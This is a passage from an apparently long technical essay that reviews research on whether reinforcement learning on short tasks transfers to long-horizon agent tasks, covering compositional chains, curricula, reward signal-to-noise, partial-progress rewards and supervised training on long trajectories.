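This is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. Its conclusion about failure within a task holds only if a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one, which METR's data can't show. The apparent rise could instead mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. Still, the simulation is a good reason not to infer from Hamilton's curve that agents get more reliable as a task goes on.

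The variation between tasks weakens the case for relying on small gains in reliability. Short-task training that makes errors rarer may be enough for tasks that GPT-5 fails only occasionally. But if it fails the same task every time and succeeds at others just as long, it may lack a skill that the task requires, and greater reliability on the other steps won't supply that skill.

### More time to put things right

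Gwern's chess example, in which a grandmaster loses a very fast game and wins a slow one, points to a different weakness in the formula. An agent can use extra time to check its work, try another approach or get help. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on one step in 100 but repairs nine out of ten mistakes in time. Only one step in 1,000 then causes failure, so its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 693.

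Retrying can help even more when the agent can recognise success. If it completes an hour-long job in 30% of attempts, five independent attempts give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But that gives the agent five hours for a one-hour job. A migration that takes a person two weeks contains more necessary work, so it doesn't automatically come with spare time. Greater length helps only if chances to repair mistakes grow faster than chances to make them.

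There is some evidence that longer work isn't always harder for AI models. According to METR, OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark. A task's price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs for it, so one would expect models to fail more often at the expensive ones. The METR researcher who describes this result doesn't know why they didn't, and the result doesn't show that the models used extra time to recover from mistakes.

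A commenter replying to Gwern objected that a longer project is more likely to run into rare events, such as a recession, which an agent trained on short tasks would seldom have encountered. Gwern answered that people handle such events badly too, and that a model trained on centuries of records has data on many more crashes than any trader has lived through. The commenter replied that generals also study past wars and still make new mistakes.

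Extra time also does little to fix a mistake that the agent doesn't notice. In the conversion task, the script prints the dates in the wrong order, so the agent can see the mistake and fix it at once. But if a migration silently drops a customer's old invoices, the agent can spend another week on the project and never look for them. Worse, it may build later tables from the incomplete records, so the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, the longer it takes to repair.

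## Tests of models trained on short tasks and given longer ones

If a long task were only many short ones, RL on single steps would help with long tasks even more than with short ones, because the gain at each step would multiply. Sumeet Motwani and colleagues tested this prediction in *h1*. They took school arithmetic problems from a collection called GSM8K and linked them so that each answer supplied a number in the next problem. One of their chains, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

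1. Weng earns 12 dollars an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? (10 dollars)
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times the first answer. She has half the money, her parents give her 15 dollars, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? (5 dollars)
3. Twice a week, James writes a letter to each of two friends. Each letter has as many pages as the second answer. How many pages does he write in a year? (1,040)

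The model gets the whole chain at once and earns a reward only if the last answer is right.

### What single problems don't teach

The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Before training, it solved 82.8% of single problems. It solved 35.1% of two-problem chains, compared with the 68.5% (0.828²) expected if its errors had been independent.

To explain the gap, the researchers split accuracy into two parts. The first, *p*, is the chance of solving a problem on its own. The second, σ*ⱼ*, covers whatever else the model has to get right by the time it reaches problem *j*, such as remembering the last answer and putting it in the right place. The chance of getting the first *j* problems right is then

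*sⱼ* = *p* × σ*ⱼ* × *sⱼ*₋₁,

where *s*₀ and σ₁ are both 1. For two problems this gives *s*₂ = *p*²σ₂, so σ₂ was about 0.51 before training. Joining the problems cost the model about half the pairs it should have solved.

For example, in one failed attempt the model correctly worked out that Peter had paid 20 dollars. It should have begun the next problem with 20 gallons of root beer, but it divided 20 by 4 and began with 5. Poor tracking may not be the only cause, however, because σ*ⱼ* is what remains after *p* is accounted for. The substituted numbers might also make some later problems harder.

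The researchers then compared RL on single problems with a curriculum that began with single problems and moved on to chains of two, three, four and five. Both used the same total amount of computation. The table gives the percentage of chains solved at each length.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
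| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum, up to 2 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Curriculum, up to 3 | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Curriculum, up to 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

RL on single problems raised *p* but left σ₂ at about 0.49, so performance on longer chains hardly improved. Once the curriculum reached chains of two problems, σ₂ rose to 0.76.

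The middle rows give the best evidence of length transfer. After training on chains of at most two problems, the model solved 12.1% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7%. Training on chains of three raised this to 15.6%, and adding chains of four raised it only to 18.2%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came before the model had trained on any four-problem chains.

This transfer didn't compound as chains got longer, however. Training up to pairs multiplied the success rate on pairs by 1.6, and on chains of three, four and five by about 1.4, 1.8 and 1.8. If every link had improved by the same factor as the first, the success rates on those longer chains would have risen by factors of about 2.6, 4.1 and 6.6. The model seems to have learned mainly to make the first link, which multiplies the success rate on every longer chain by roughly the same factor. That factor adds fewer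 percentage points as chains get longer, because the success rate it multiplies shrinks towards zero.

At lengths six to eight, which even the full curriculum did not include, the gains were small in absolute terms. The reported scores are consistent with a test of about 400 chains at each length, so 3.5% is about 14 correct answers. The trained model kept its advantage when every model had 128 attempts at each chain. The researchers conclude that RL taught it something new, but greater consistency at each step could also explain this advantage.

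The researchers repeated the experiment on two other models. Llama-3.2-3B was even worse at joining problems, solving 78% of single problems but only 11.8% of pairs. After training on chains no longer than pairs, it solved 35.1% of pairs, and its score on four-problem chains rose from 1.3% to 6.4%.

Training on short tasks did help the larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with longer ones. This model could already join problems fairly well. Before training, it solved 74% of single problems from MATH, a harder collection, and 52.6% of pairs, close to the 54.8% expected if errors were independent. RL on single problems then raised its score on four-problem chains from 26% to 29%, more than half the gain from a curriculum of chains up to four problems long. Model size may not be the only reason the two models differed, because the researchers also built these chains differently. They rewrote a number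 in each later problem in terms of the previous answer without changing its value, so the problems themselves stayed the same.

### Harder mathematics and other subjects

The curriculum also improved the 3-billion-parameter model's results on problems that were not chained together. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after RL on single GSM8K problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the doubling that the researchers emphasise is an increase from about 1.5 problems solved on average to about 3.

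The curriculum raised the score in propositional logic from 22.9% to 47.1%, the largest gain outside mathematics, whereas RL on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. But the curriculum also lowered the score in geometry from 3.7% to 2.6%, and from 76.2% to 74.9% on a test based on the Game of Life, in which simple rules change a grid of cells. These drops are small, but they suggest that practice with chains doesn't improve every kind of reasoning.

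### Learning to combine skills

Several other groups have found that a model needs practice at combining skills, and that practising the separate skills isn't enough.

*Composition-RL* (2026) used larger models. The researchers joined existing problems in pairs, trained models on the pairs with RL, and tested them on chains of three. They compared the results with those of RL on the original, separate problems. Training on pairs raised accuracy on triples from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 46% to 74% with 8 billion, from 70% to 80% with 14 billion, and from 58% to 78% with 30 billion. These gains are much larger than those in *h1*, though a chain of three is only one problem longer than a pair.

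School problems may also resemble something in a model's pre-training text. To avoid this, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used artificial functions that transform strings of letters. If *f* reverses a string and *g* repeats its first letter, for example, then *g*(*f*("cat")) is "ttac". The model first learned each function separately through next-token training. RL on pairs of functions then taught it to handle pairs it hadn't practised. It could also handle combinations of more than two functions, which it had never seen during RL.

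The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. But RL helped only when the training problems required the model to combine functions. Yuan and colleagues report that a model that practised only single functions excelled at those but couldn't combine them.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, made the same comparison with operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or a search tree. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations and another on sequences of 5 to 10 operations, each applied to the result of the one before. They then tested both on sequences of up to 30 operations.

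Practice on single operations helped only slightly with sequences made up entirely of insertions, and little or not at all with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Practice on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. Both copies of the model had the same number of training updates, but the one trained on sequences got more practice at individual operations because each sequence contained several. That extra practice is unlikely to explain why it did better on sequences, because the two copies did about equally well on single operations.

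He and colleagues also tried a task that splits into branches whose results must later be combined. All the models were nearly perfect at the separate operations. As the task grew, the accuracy of the copy trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero. The copy trained on the whole task did much better but also declined sharply. Combining branches requires a result the model produced some time ago, not just the latest one.

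Their explanation is that single exercises don't cover the situations that arise inside a sequence. They prove that

chance of failing the sequence ≤ *C* × error rate on single exercises.

The factor *C* is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often a situation comes up in a whole sequence to how often it comes up in the exercises. If lopsided search trees come up once in a typical ten-step sequence but in only one exercise in 1,000, *C* is at least 1,000. A model that gets every lopsided tree wrong could then score 99.9% on the exercises but fail most sequences. Even if the exercises match the sequences perfectly, *C* equals the number of steps, which gives roughly the compounding of errors described earlier.

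The formula limits how badly a model can do but doesn't predict that it will do badly. Still, it makes Ruthenis's point that an agent's own earlier actions create unfamiliar situations more precise. It also suggests that a developer who knows which situations arise late in a task could add them to the short exercises. That is easy for a Sudoku board, but for the second week of a database migration, somebody would first have to find out what those situations are.

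The researchers also ran a small test with requests to use software tools. Training on requests that needed one tool call didn't carry over well to requests that needed several. Because those calls could run in parallel, the test measured doing more things at once rather than following a longer chain of steps.

*OMEGA* (2025) tested mathematics problems that require merging two techniques, not just applying one after the other. After RL on the separate techniques, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required both. There was some transfer when the two techniques were closely related. Such problems can be short, so the result is about the missing-skills premise in the case against short tasks, not about length itself.

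### Where the first success comes from

If practice on combinations is what matters, a model must succeed at some combinations before RL can reinforce them. The experiments give conflicting results on whether RL can produce those first successes.

*Select and Improve* (2026) used RL to train models on three- to five-part chains of algebra problems. RL substantially improved the models if their earlier SFT had included some two-part chains, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the models could already do every part. The researchers note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions through RL.

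A difference in starting point might explain it. Yuan and colleagues began RL with pairs of functions, which a model that knows both may sometimes combine correctly by chance. A model that has never combined functions will almost never complete a chain of three to five, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, RL alone never reached 3% accuracy. A short stage of SFT on combinations brought the model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% with half as much training data as the unsuccessful run. With an easier set of functions, the model reached 48% after SFT and 61% after RL.

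Ma and Anand (2026) are more sceptical about RL. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, they tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on writing short programs out of known functions. They found that SFT gave the models whatever ability they had to combine functions, and that RL preserved this ability without extending it to deeper combinations.

The paper also found that a handful of SFT examples was enough if they had no shortcuts, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. For instance, a program that makes two quarter-turns gives the same result as one half-turn, so a model that knows the half-turn can produce the result without combining any operations. This matters for anyone who builds long training tasks, because a task that looks long may have a short solution.

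Because it is hard to know what a commercial model has already learned before an experiment begins, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built their own model for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. It had only 100 million parameters, and they pre-trained it entirely on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran RL on problems from four ranges of operation counts and counted a solution as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right.

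On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL made the model more likely to succeed at the first attempt but didn't increase the share of problems it could solve within 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations did increase that share, both on problems of that size and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had never seen. Training on problems already within the model's range, or too far beyond it, brought no such gain.

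The researchers call the useful range the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but occasionally succeeds. Whether the tasks fell within this range could explain much of the disagreement. In *Select and Improve*, chains of three to five may have been too hard for a model that had never combined anything. The same might be true of the programs Ma and Anand used, though Ma and Anand could also have found a real limit on what RL teaches.

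The result for 15 to 20 operations shows length transfer in a model whose whole training history is known. A small qualification is that the researchers counted all the operations in a problem, some of which don't depend on each other, so the longest chain of dependent steps may be shorter than the count.

### When the work piles up

In the arithmetic chains, the model had to carry forward only one number, but a real project leaves behind files, notes and half-finished work. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* examines how this affects a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Through SFT, the model learned four-step workflows perfectly, but it then completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and no sixteen-step ones. A copy trained directly on sixteen-step workflows completed 17 out of 20, so the model could learn workflows of that length.

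In those tests, the model saw the contents of every file the workflow had produced so far. The researchers then hid all the contents except those needed for the next step. With no further training, the model that had practised only four-step workflows completed all 20 eight-step workflows and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step ones. So most of the failure came from the extra file contents rather than the number of decisions.

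Hiding the other files also gives the model a hint, because whatever remains visible must be relevant. To measure the hint's effect, the researchers named the needed files but left everything visible. The model then completed 7 out of 20 sixteen-step workflows, compared with 19 when the other files were also hidden. The amount of text doesn't seem to be the problem. Adding eight irrelevant tables to the eight-step workflows more than quadrupled the length of the input, but successes fell only from 8 to 7 out of 20. Perhaps the leftovers of the model's own work are more confusing than unrelated material because they look as though they might be needed.

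This supports Zhang and Khattab's idea that a harness can make a late step look like an early one. But the test program used the correct next step to choose which files to show, and a harness for a real migration would have to select the relevant files without that information. When the researchers used a simpler rule and showed only the two newest files, the model completed between 0 and 4 of 20 sixteen-step workflows, depending on the set of tasks.

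Models can also come to depend on seeing only the files they need. Models trained on sixteen-step workflows with only those files visible completed all 50 test workflows under the same condition. They completed none when every file was visible, and this happened in all three training runs.

These results are limited evidence about RL in large models because the experiments used SFT and a small model. He et al. compared SFT and RL on their mixed insertions and deletions and found that SFT on worked solutions did well at the lengths in the training data but much worse on longer sequences, while RL held up better. Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and was not trained on these workflows, completed 16 of the 20 sixteen-step workflows when every file was visible.

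Even the 27-billion-parameter model did much worse on longer tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The researchers used SFT to train it on tasks that take at most 24 actions. It then succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at new tasks of that length, but in only 5 of 30 at tasks that take 41 to 100 actions. The longer tasks were also of different kinds, so length may not be the cause of the drop.

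Training on a mixture of lengths made the model choose the same next action as the reference solution more often, 82% of the time instead of 70%, but the model completed only 27 of 90 attempts instead of 46. Accuracy on single steps was a poor guide to whether the model finished the task, which is hard to reconcile with the simple formula for compounding errors.

### Why some experiments find transfer and others don't

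Transfer to longer tasks depends largely on whether the model has learned to combine steps. If it hasn't, training on isolated steps rarely teaches it to. Larger models have this problem too, though to a lesser degree. In *Composition-RL*, even the 30-billion-parameter model gained 20 points on triples from training on pairs.

The tasks that laboratories call short already involve several linked steps, so this is less discouraging for them than it sounds. In the data-conversion task, for example, each action depends on the last. Training on such tasks is more like training on sequences of 5 to 10 operations than on single insertions. The relevant experiments are therefore those that train on short sequences and test on longer ones.

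| Study | Longest in training | Tested at | Times as long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h1* | 5 problems | 6–8 problems | 1.2–1.6 | 2–4% solved, up from under 1% |
| *Composition-RL* | 2 problems | 3 problems | 1.5 | 69–80% solved, against 40–70% after RL on single problems |
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | 14 operations | 15–20 operations | 1.1–1.4 | More problems solved within 128 attempts |
| He and colleagues | 10 operations | Up to 30 operations | Up to 3 | Better than without training, but falling with length |
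| *State Representation* (SFT), all files visible | 4 steps | 8 and 16 steps | 2 and 4 | 25% and 0% solved |
| *State Representation* (SFT), needed files visible | 4 steps | 8 and 16 steps | 2 and 4 | 100% and 90% solved |

The RL experiments all find some transfer, but only to somewhat longer tasks. In Kim and colleagues' puzzles, training with up to 30 empty cells carried over to 45, which is in the same range. None of these experiments tested anything close to the 80-fold jump from a one-hour conversion to a two-week migration. The last row shows that a fourfold jump is possible when every step comes with exactly the information it needs, and the row above it shows how much can go wrong otherwise.

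Whether RL carries over depends on a task's structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on this game carried over to larger sets of numbers and to arrangements of operations that the model hadn't practised. But the model remained weak at expressions such as 9 − (2 × (3 + 1)), where the part to work out first comes last. The expression ((3 + 1) × 2) − 9, where that part comes first, has the same number of operations and the same depth of nesting. The first kind may be harder for a model that writes from left to right because it has to write the beginning before it has worked out the end. Long projects often have this structure, since an early decision can depend on what will be needed later.

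None of these tasks requires the model to notice and repair an old mistake. An early error in an arithmetic chain can ruin the answer, but the model can still see the whole chain. In the workflows, the system rejects a wrong action before it does any damage. The experiments don't show whether catching a two-week-old mistake takes the same skill as catching a recent one.

These results do support the curriculum claim. If each stage of a curriculum increases the length of task a model can complete by half, getting from one-hour tasks to two-week tasks (80 working hours) takes 11 stages. If each stage triples that length, it takes 4. Either way, most of the stages need tasks far longer than an hour.

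## Whether models can be trained on long tasks directly

If training on short tasks only partly prepares a model for long ones, a laboratory could train it on long tasks directly. It could have the model attempt the two-week database migration repeatedly and reward the attempts that end with a working system.

Training directly on long tasks soon becomes difficult. The model learns nothing from a batch with no successes, and when an attempt does succeed, a single score applies to thousands of actions. Each attempt is also slow. By Ord's figures, an 80-hour migration would take about 53 million output tokens, which is six days at 100 tokens a second. If each update had to wait for a new round of attempts to finish, a hundred updates would take about 20 months.

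### Counting the successes in a batch

Motwani and colleagues work out in *h1* how quickly the learning signal fades with length. They consider a chain of *H* linked problems with an outcome reward. Let *q*ⱼ be the chance of getting problem *j* right after getting all the earlier ones right. The chance of completing the first *h* problems is then

*s*ₕ = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₕ.

After a batch of *N* rollouts, the algorithm estimates which change to the model would raise *s*ₕ fastest. The estimate is an average over the rollouts, so it depends partly on luck. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the squared size of the true effect divided by the variance of the estimate. For the part of the model that controls problem *k*, let *g* be the rate at which changing that part raises *q*ₖ. When success is rare, the derivation runs roughly as follows:

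1. Since *q*ₖ is one factor in *s*ₕ, the change raises *s*ₕ at the rate *g* × *s*ₕ/*q*ₖ. The squared signal is *g*²*s*ₕ²/*q*ₖ².
2. Nearly all the noise comes from the few rollouts that succeed. They make up a fraction *s*ₕ of the total, and each contributes a push of size *g*/*q*ₖ. The variance for one rollout is therefore about *g*²*s*ₕ/*q*ₖ², and averaging over the batch divides it by *N*.
3. When we divide the signal by the noise, *g* and *q*ₖ cancel, which leaves

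signal-to-noise ratio ≈ *N* × *s*ₕ.

This ratio is the expected number of successful rollouts in the batch. A ratio of 1 gives half the improvement that a noise-free update would guarantee.

Suppose a model gets each problem right half the time. It completes a chain of 10 about once in 1,000 attempts and a chain of 20 about once in a million, so the batch size has to grow exponentially with the length of the chain. The improvement from a noise-free update also shrinks in proportion to the square of the success rate, so even an enormous batch would improve the model only slightly per update.

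A curriculum avoids this by adding problem *k* only after the model has become reliable on the problems before it. Most rollouts then reach problem *k*, and the result there usually decides the reward. The batch size now depends on the opposite difficulty, which is that failures become rare as the model approaches mastery. To complete the whole chain with probability *c*, the model can fail each problem with probability at most about

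ε = −ln *c* / *H*.

Near that point the signal-to-noise ratio is about *N*ε, so *N* has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, and therefore to *H*. The table compares the two batch sizes for a model that starts at 50% per problem and must end up completing half its chains. It leaves out constant factors, so only the growth in its figures is meaningful.

| Problems in the chain | Rollouts per update, full length from the start | Rollouts per update, curriculum |
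|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 7 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 14 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 29 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 58 |

A curriculum still takes a lot of compute as chains get longer. If every stage takes the same number of updates and the tokens in a rollout grow in proportion to the chain's length, doubling the final length multiplies the total tokens by about eight.

### What the derivation assumes

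The most important assumption is that each position in the chain has its own parameters. Under this assumption, training on shorter chains can improve the model's basic accuracy but not the extra skill needed further along. So the derivation assumes rather than shows that this skill doesn't carry over. If positions share some of the skill, as the experiments with somewhat longer chains suggest, the model starts each new stage of a curriculum with part of the skill already learned.

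Motwani and colleagues also assume that the model forgets little as it moves on, that small changes to its parameters have smoothly varying effects, and that the untrained model's success rate on each problem is not close to 0 or 1. They treat every mistake as fatal. Their algorithm subtracts the average success rate from each reward, which is roughly what GRPO does.

That last assumption matters a lot. A model that gets each problem right 95% of the time completes a chain of 20 in 36% of attempts, so training at full length would be easy. The same applies to real tasks. By Ord's half-life formula, a model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours would complete an 80-hour task once in 32 attempts. The formula may be badly wrong so far beyond the horizon, but if it's roughly right, a batch of 300 rollouts would contain about nine successes. Direct training is hopeless only when a task is far beyond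 the model's current reach, and that reach has grown quickly.

The experiments in *h1* only partly match the theory. The model solved 3.6% of chains of five before training and 9.8% after the curriculum. When it was trained only on chains of five, with the same amount of computation, it solved 1.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 336 chains, which would mean about 12 correct answers before training and 5 after training only on chains of five. The model clearly learned little about chains of five from that training, but with so few correct answers, we can't be confident that it got worse.

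Training on a random mixture of lengths from one to five lowered the model's success rate on pairs from 35.1% to 12.7%. The theory doesn't predict this decline. It predicts only that learning from a mixture should be about *H* times slower than learning from a curriculum, because only one batch in *H* has the most useful length.

### Giving the agent more steps as it learns

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, tried a different kind of curriculum. They kept the same tasks and gradually raised the number of actions the agent could take. Their agent, Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, browsed websites by clicking, typing, scrolling and searching. The researchers trained it with a simple form of RL that discards failed rollouts and makes every action in the successful ones more likely.

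They first tried fixed limits of 5, 10 and 20 actions on 750 tasks from WebArena, a collection of simulated websites. With a limit of 5, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped too early in tests that allowed 30 actions. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly and, early in training, came to favour going back and clicking on random links.

The slow learning is a credit assignment problem, because the algorithm reinforces any aimless clicking in a successful rollout along with the actions that helped. Rare success doesn't explain it, since a higher limit on rollout length gives the same agent more chances to succeed.

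The researchers then started with a limit of 10 actions and raised it after every round of training. Adding one action per round gave a success rate of 29.5% after ten rounds. Multiplying the starting limit by the round number, up to a maximum of 30, gave 32.25%. This second schedule beat the fixed limit of 20 by nearly 3 points and used 40% fewer training steps, but there were only 62 test tasks, so 3 points is about two tasks. The slower schedule's limit had only reached about 20 actions by the end, which may be why it did worse.

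A larger experiment by Shen and colleagues gives much better evidence. They generated 128,000 training tasks for WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites, and 11,000 for WebArena.

| Limit on actions during training | WebVoyager, 427 tasks | WebArena, 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

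With a limit of 30 from the start, the agent came to explore aimlessly and scored more than 10 points below the untrained model on WebVoyager. With the rising limit, rollouts were shorter at first and grew longer as the agent learned to search again or go back when it got stuck.

This shows that the order of training matters, but it doesn't show that RL can teach tasks that need 30 actions, because most of the WebArena tasks need about six. *KLong* (2026) applies a similar schedule to tasks that exceed a model's usual limits on context and time. The developers first use SFT on long rollouts cut into pieces, then RL with progressively longer time limits. They report that their agent substantially outperforms strong baselines on extremely long tasks and also improves on other coding tasks.

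### Paying for partial progress

A developer can also reward the model before it finishes the task. In Motwani and colleagues' analysis, training with a reward for each correct step requires a batch size that grows only linearly with task length, as training with a curriculum does. But it is hard to choose rewards that don't teach the model to collect partial credit and never finish.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, do this with one worked solution per problem:

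1. They list the intermediate results in the solution, ending with the final answer. In a proof, these might be lemmas.
2. They cut each of the model's rollouts into segments.
3. After each segment, a judge counts how many of the listed results the rollout has reached so far. The judge can be a program or another language model.
4. The reward for the segment is the increase in that count.
5. A rollout that reaches the final answer by another route gets credit for every result on the list.

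Under the last rule, nothing scores higher than reaching the answer. The segment rewards add up to the final count, and a model can earn the maximum every time only by always reaching the answer. The best possible policy is therefore the same as with an outcome reward, but a model may still pick up bad habits during training.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on artificial word problems of different lengths, where length is the number of links between the given facts and the answer.

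| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Partial progress, one score per rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Partial progress, a score for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

These results help separate the problem of rare success from that of poor credit assignment. Giving a whole rollout one score for its progress lets failed rollouts receive some reward, and this was enough for a large gain at length 16. At length 24 it no longer helped. The model improved further only when the algorithm also used information about which segment had made the progress.

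Access to worked solutions alone doesn't explain the gains, since two other methods that used them scored 12.6% and 10.2% at length 16. A method that rewarded segments for logical consistency scored only 7.5%, perhaps because a statement can be correct without bringing the model closer to the answer.

The benefits were smaller on real mathematics. The new method raised success on held-out problems from 41.6% to 45.9%, compared with 44.1% for an outcome reward. On the 2025 AIME competition, it scored 53.5%, below the 56.0% for the outcome reward.

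The method did help with problems that the base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 16 attempts. On these, Fu and colleagues found that training with a limit of 4,000 tokens led to better results at 16,000 tokens than training with a limit of 8,000. They think the model with the 8,000-token limit learned to guess early so that it could finish in time, while the model with the 4,000-token limit couldn't finish either way and so learned to make progress instead. If so, training with a short limit can prepare a model for longer tasks better than training with a somewhat longer one, provided that the reward doesn't depend on finishing.

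A database migration would be harder to score. Fu and colleagues assume that a model never loses progress, which is reasonable for a proof because a proved lemma stays proved. But an agent that copies a customer table correctly on the third day may corrupt it on the eighth. A developer could recheck all earlier work after every segment and take back credit for anything broken. The rewards would still add up to the final count, as long as the checks caught any damage. The developer would also need a worked solution for each migration. Fu and colleagues leave coding agents to future research.

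### Keeping the hardware busy

Curricula and partial rewards make rollouts more informative, but long rollouts still leave expensive hardware idle. Suppose 15 rollouts finish within an hour and the sixteenth takes six hours. If the same processors alternate between producing rollouts and training on them, most of them sit idle for five hours. A developer could divide the processors into two fixed groups, one producing rollouts and the other training on them, so that training starts as soon as some rollouts are ready. But the training group sits idle whenever too few rollouts are finished.

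In *QwenGyre* (2026), the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models present an RL framework for very long tasks and compare it with both of these arrangements. They call it elastic, presumably because processors can move between the two jobs as the workload changes. They test it on command-line tasks, changes to existing software, and building whole repositories from written descriptions.

The repository tasks also need a different kind of grader. An existing project usually has tests that can check a change, but a new repository doesn't. During training, a separate model, Qwen 3.7-Max, scores the code using independently written tests.

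Better scheduling reduces the compute each rollout takes but doesn't make success more common. In the example where every extra problem halves the success rate, halving the compute per rollout allows only one more problem for the same total compute. Scheduling helps much more once a curriculum or partial rewards have dealt with the exponential growth in the number of rollouts needed per success.

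### What models learn from longer examples

SFT avoids the problem of rare success because a stronger model has already produced the successful rollouts. SFT results are only indirect evidence about RL, but they can show which habits long examples contain.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B on about 59,400 rollouts by DeepSeek-V3.2. They trained separate copies on the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 and 16,384 response tokens of each rollout, and call these settings 4K, 8K, 12K and 16K. The tasks were the same in each setting, so a 16K model simply saw more of each long rollout. They gave every model eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench.

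| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time in hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes after an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |

Training on more of each rollout helped, up to 12K. The 4K model tended to stop too early, possibly because the only endings in its training data came from short rollouts.

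Dang and colleagues emphasise that longer examples improved recovery from errors. But recoveries made up 78% of successes at 4K and 75% at 16K, so they grew no faster than successes overall. The clearest example of better recovery is a task to repair an outdated Fortran build, where the agent has to see the build fail before it can fix it. The 8K model succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and the 16K model in 7. The 16K model also needed fewer rounds of commands, so it didn't succeed just by trying for longer.

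On other tasks, the 16K model seemed to keep working when it should have stopped. On a task in the text editor Vim, the 8K model succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13 rounds on average, while the 16K model succeeded in 3 and took 23. This example proves little, because Dang and colleagues treat a difference of one or two successes on a single task as noise, and the 4K model took longer than either, at 28 rounds.

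A web-scraping task gives somewhat better evidence. Successes fell from 8 of 8 at 8K to 5 of 8 at 16K, seemingly because the 16K agent often had a working script but broke it or got stuck trying to fix a small formatting problem. Across all tasks, the average successful run grew from 10.8 rounds at 12K to 12.7 at 16K. Overwork is therefore a plausible side effect of long examples, but the effect was modest and didn't appear on every task.

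Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, report much more positive results with a system called TerminalHorizon. They trained Qwen3.5-27B with supervised fine-tuning on 2,852 rollouts averaging 53 rounds of interaction. Rollouts from the same teacher model on nine earlier collections of terminal tasks averaged 4 to 16 rounds. The model improved on all 12 benchmarks, gaining 14.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 11.7 on AutomationBench, which tests workplace tasks.

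Zou and colleagues noticed that a task can look long even though its files already contain most of the solution. For example, a task might ask an agent to write a core function that the supplied code already includes, leaving the agent only one constant to change. They had an independent agent attempt each task, looked for work it had been able to skip, and rebuilt the task so that the work was necessary. They then added requirements that depended on earlier results. Across the finished rollouts, the longest chain of actions linked by feedback had a median length of 25 rounds.

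These gains may come from better tasks or a stronger teacher rather than greater length, since the main comparison is with the untrained model. Dang and colleagues isolated the effect of length more cleanly, though in a smaller model, and found that greater length didn't always help. The two results are compatible if length helps only when the later part of a rollout contains new work that depends on the earlier part.

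The value of persistence also depends on the task. When Zou and colleagues gave their model several research projects with 12 hours for each, it kept experimenting after its first working solution and used the results to improve its methods. This habit is useful in open-ended research but harmful when a script already works.

### Whether long training builds on short-task skill

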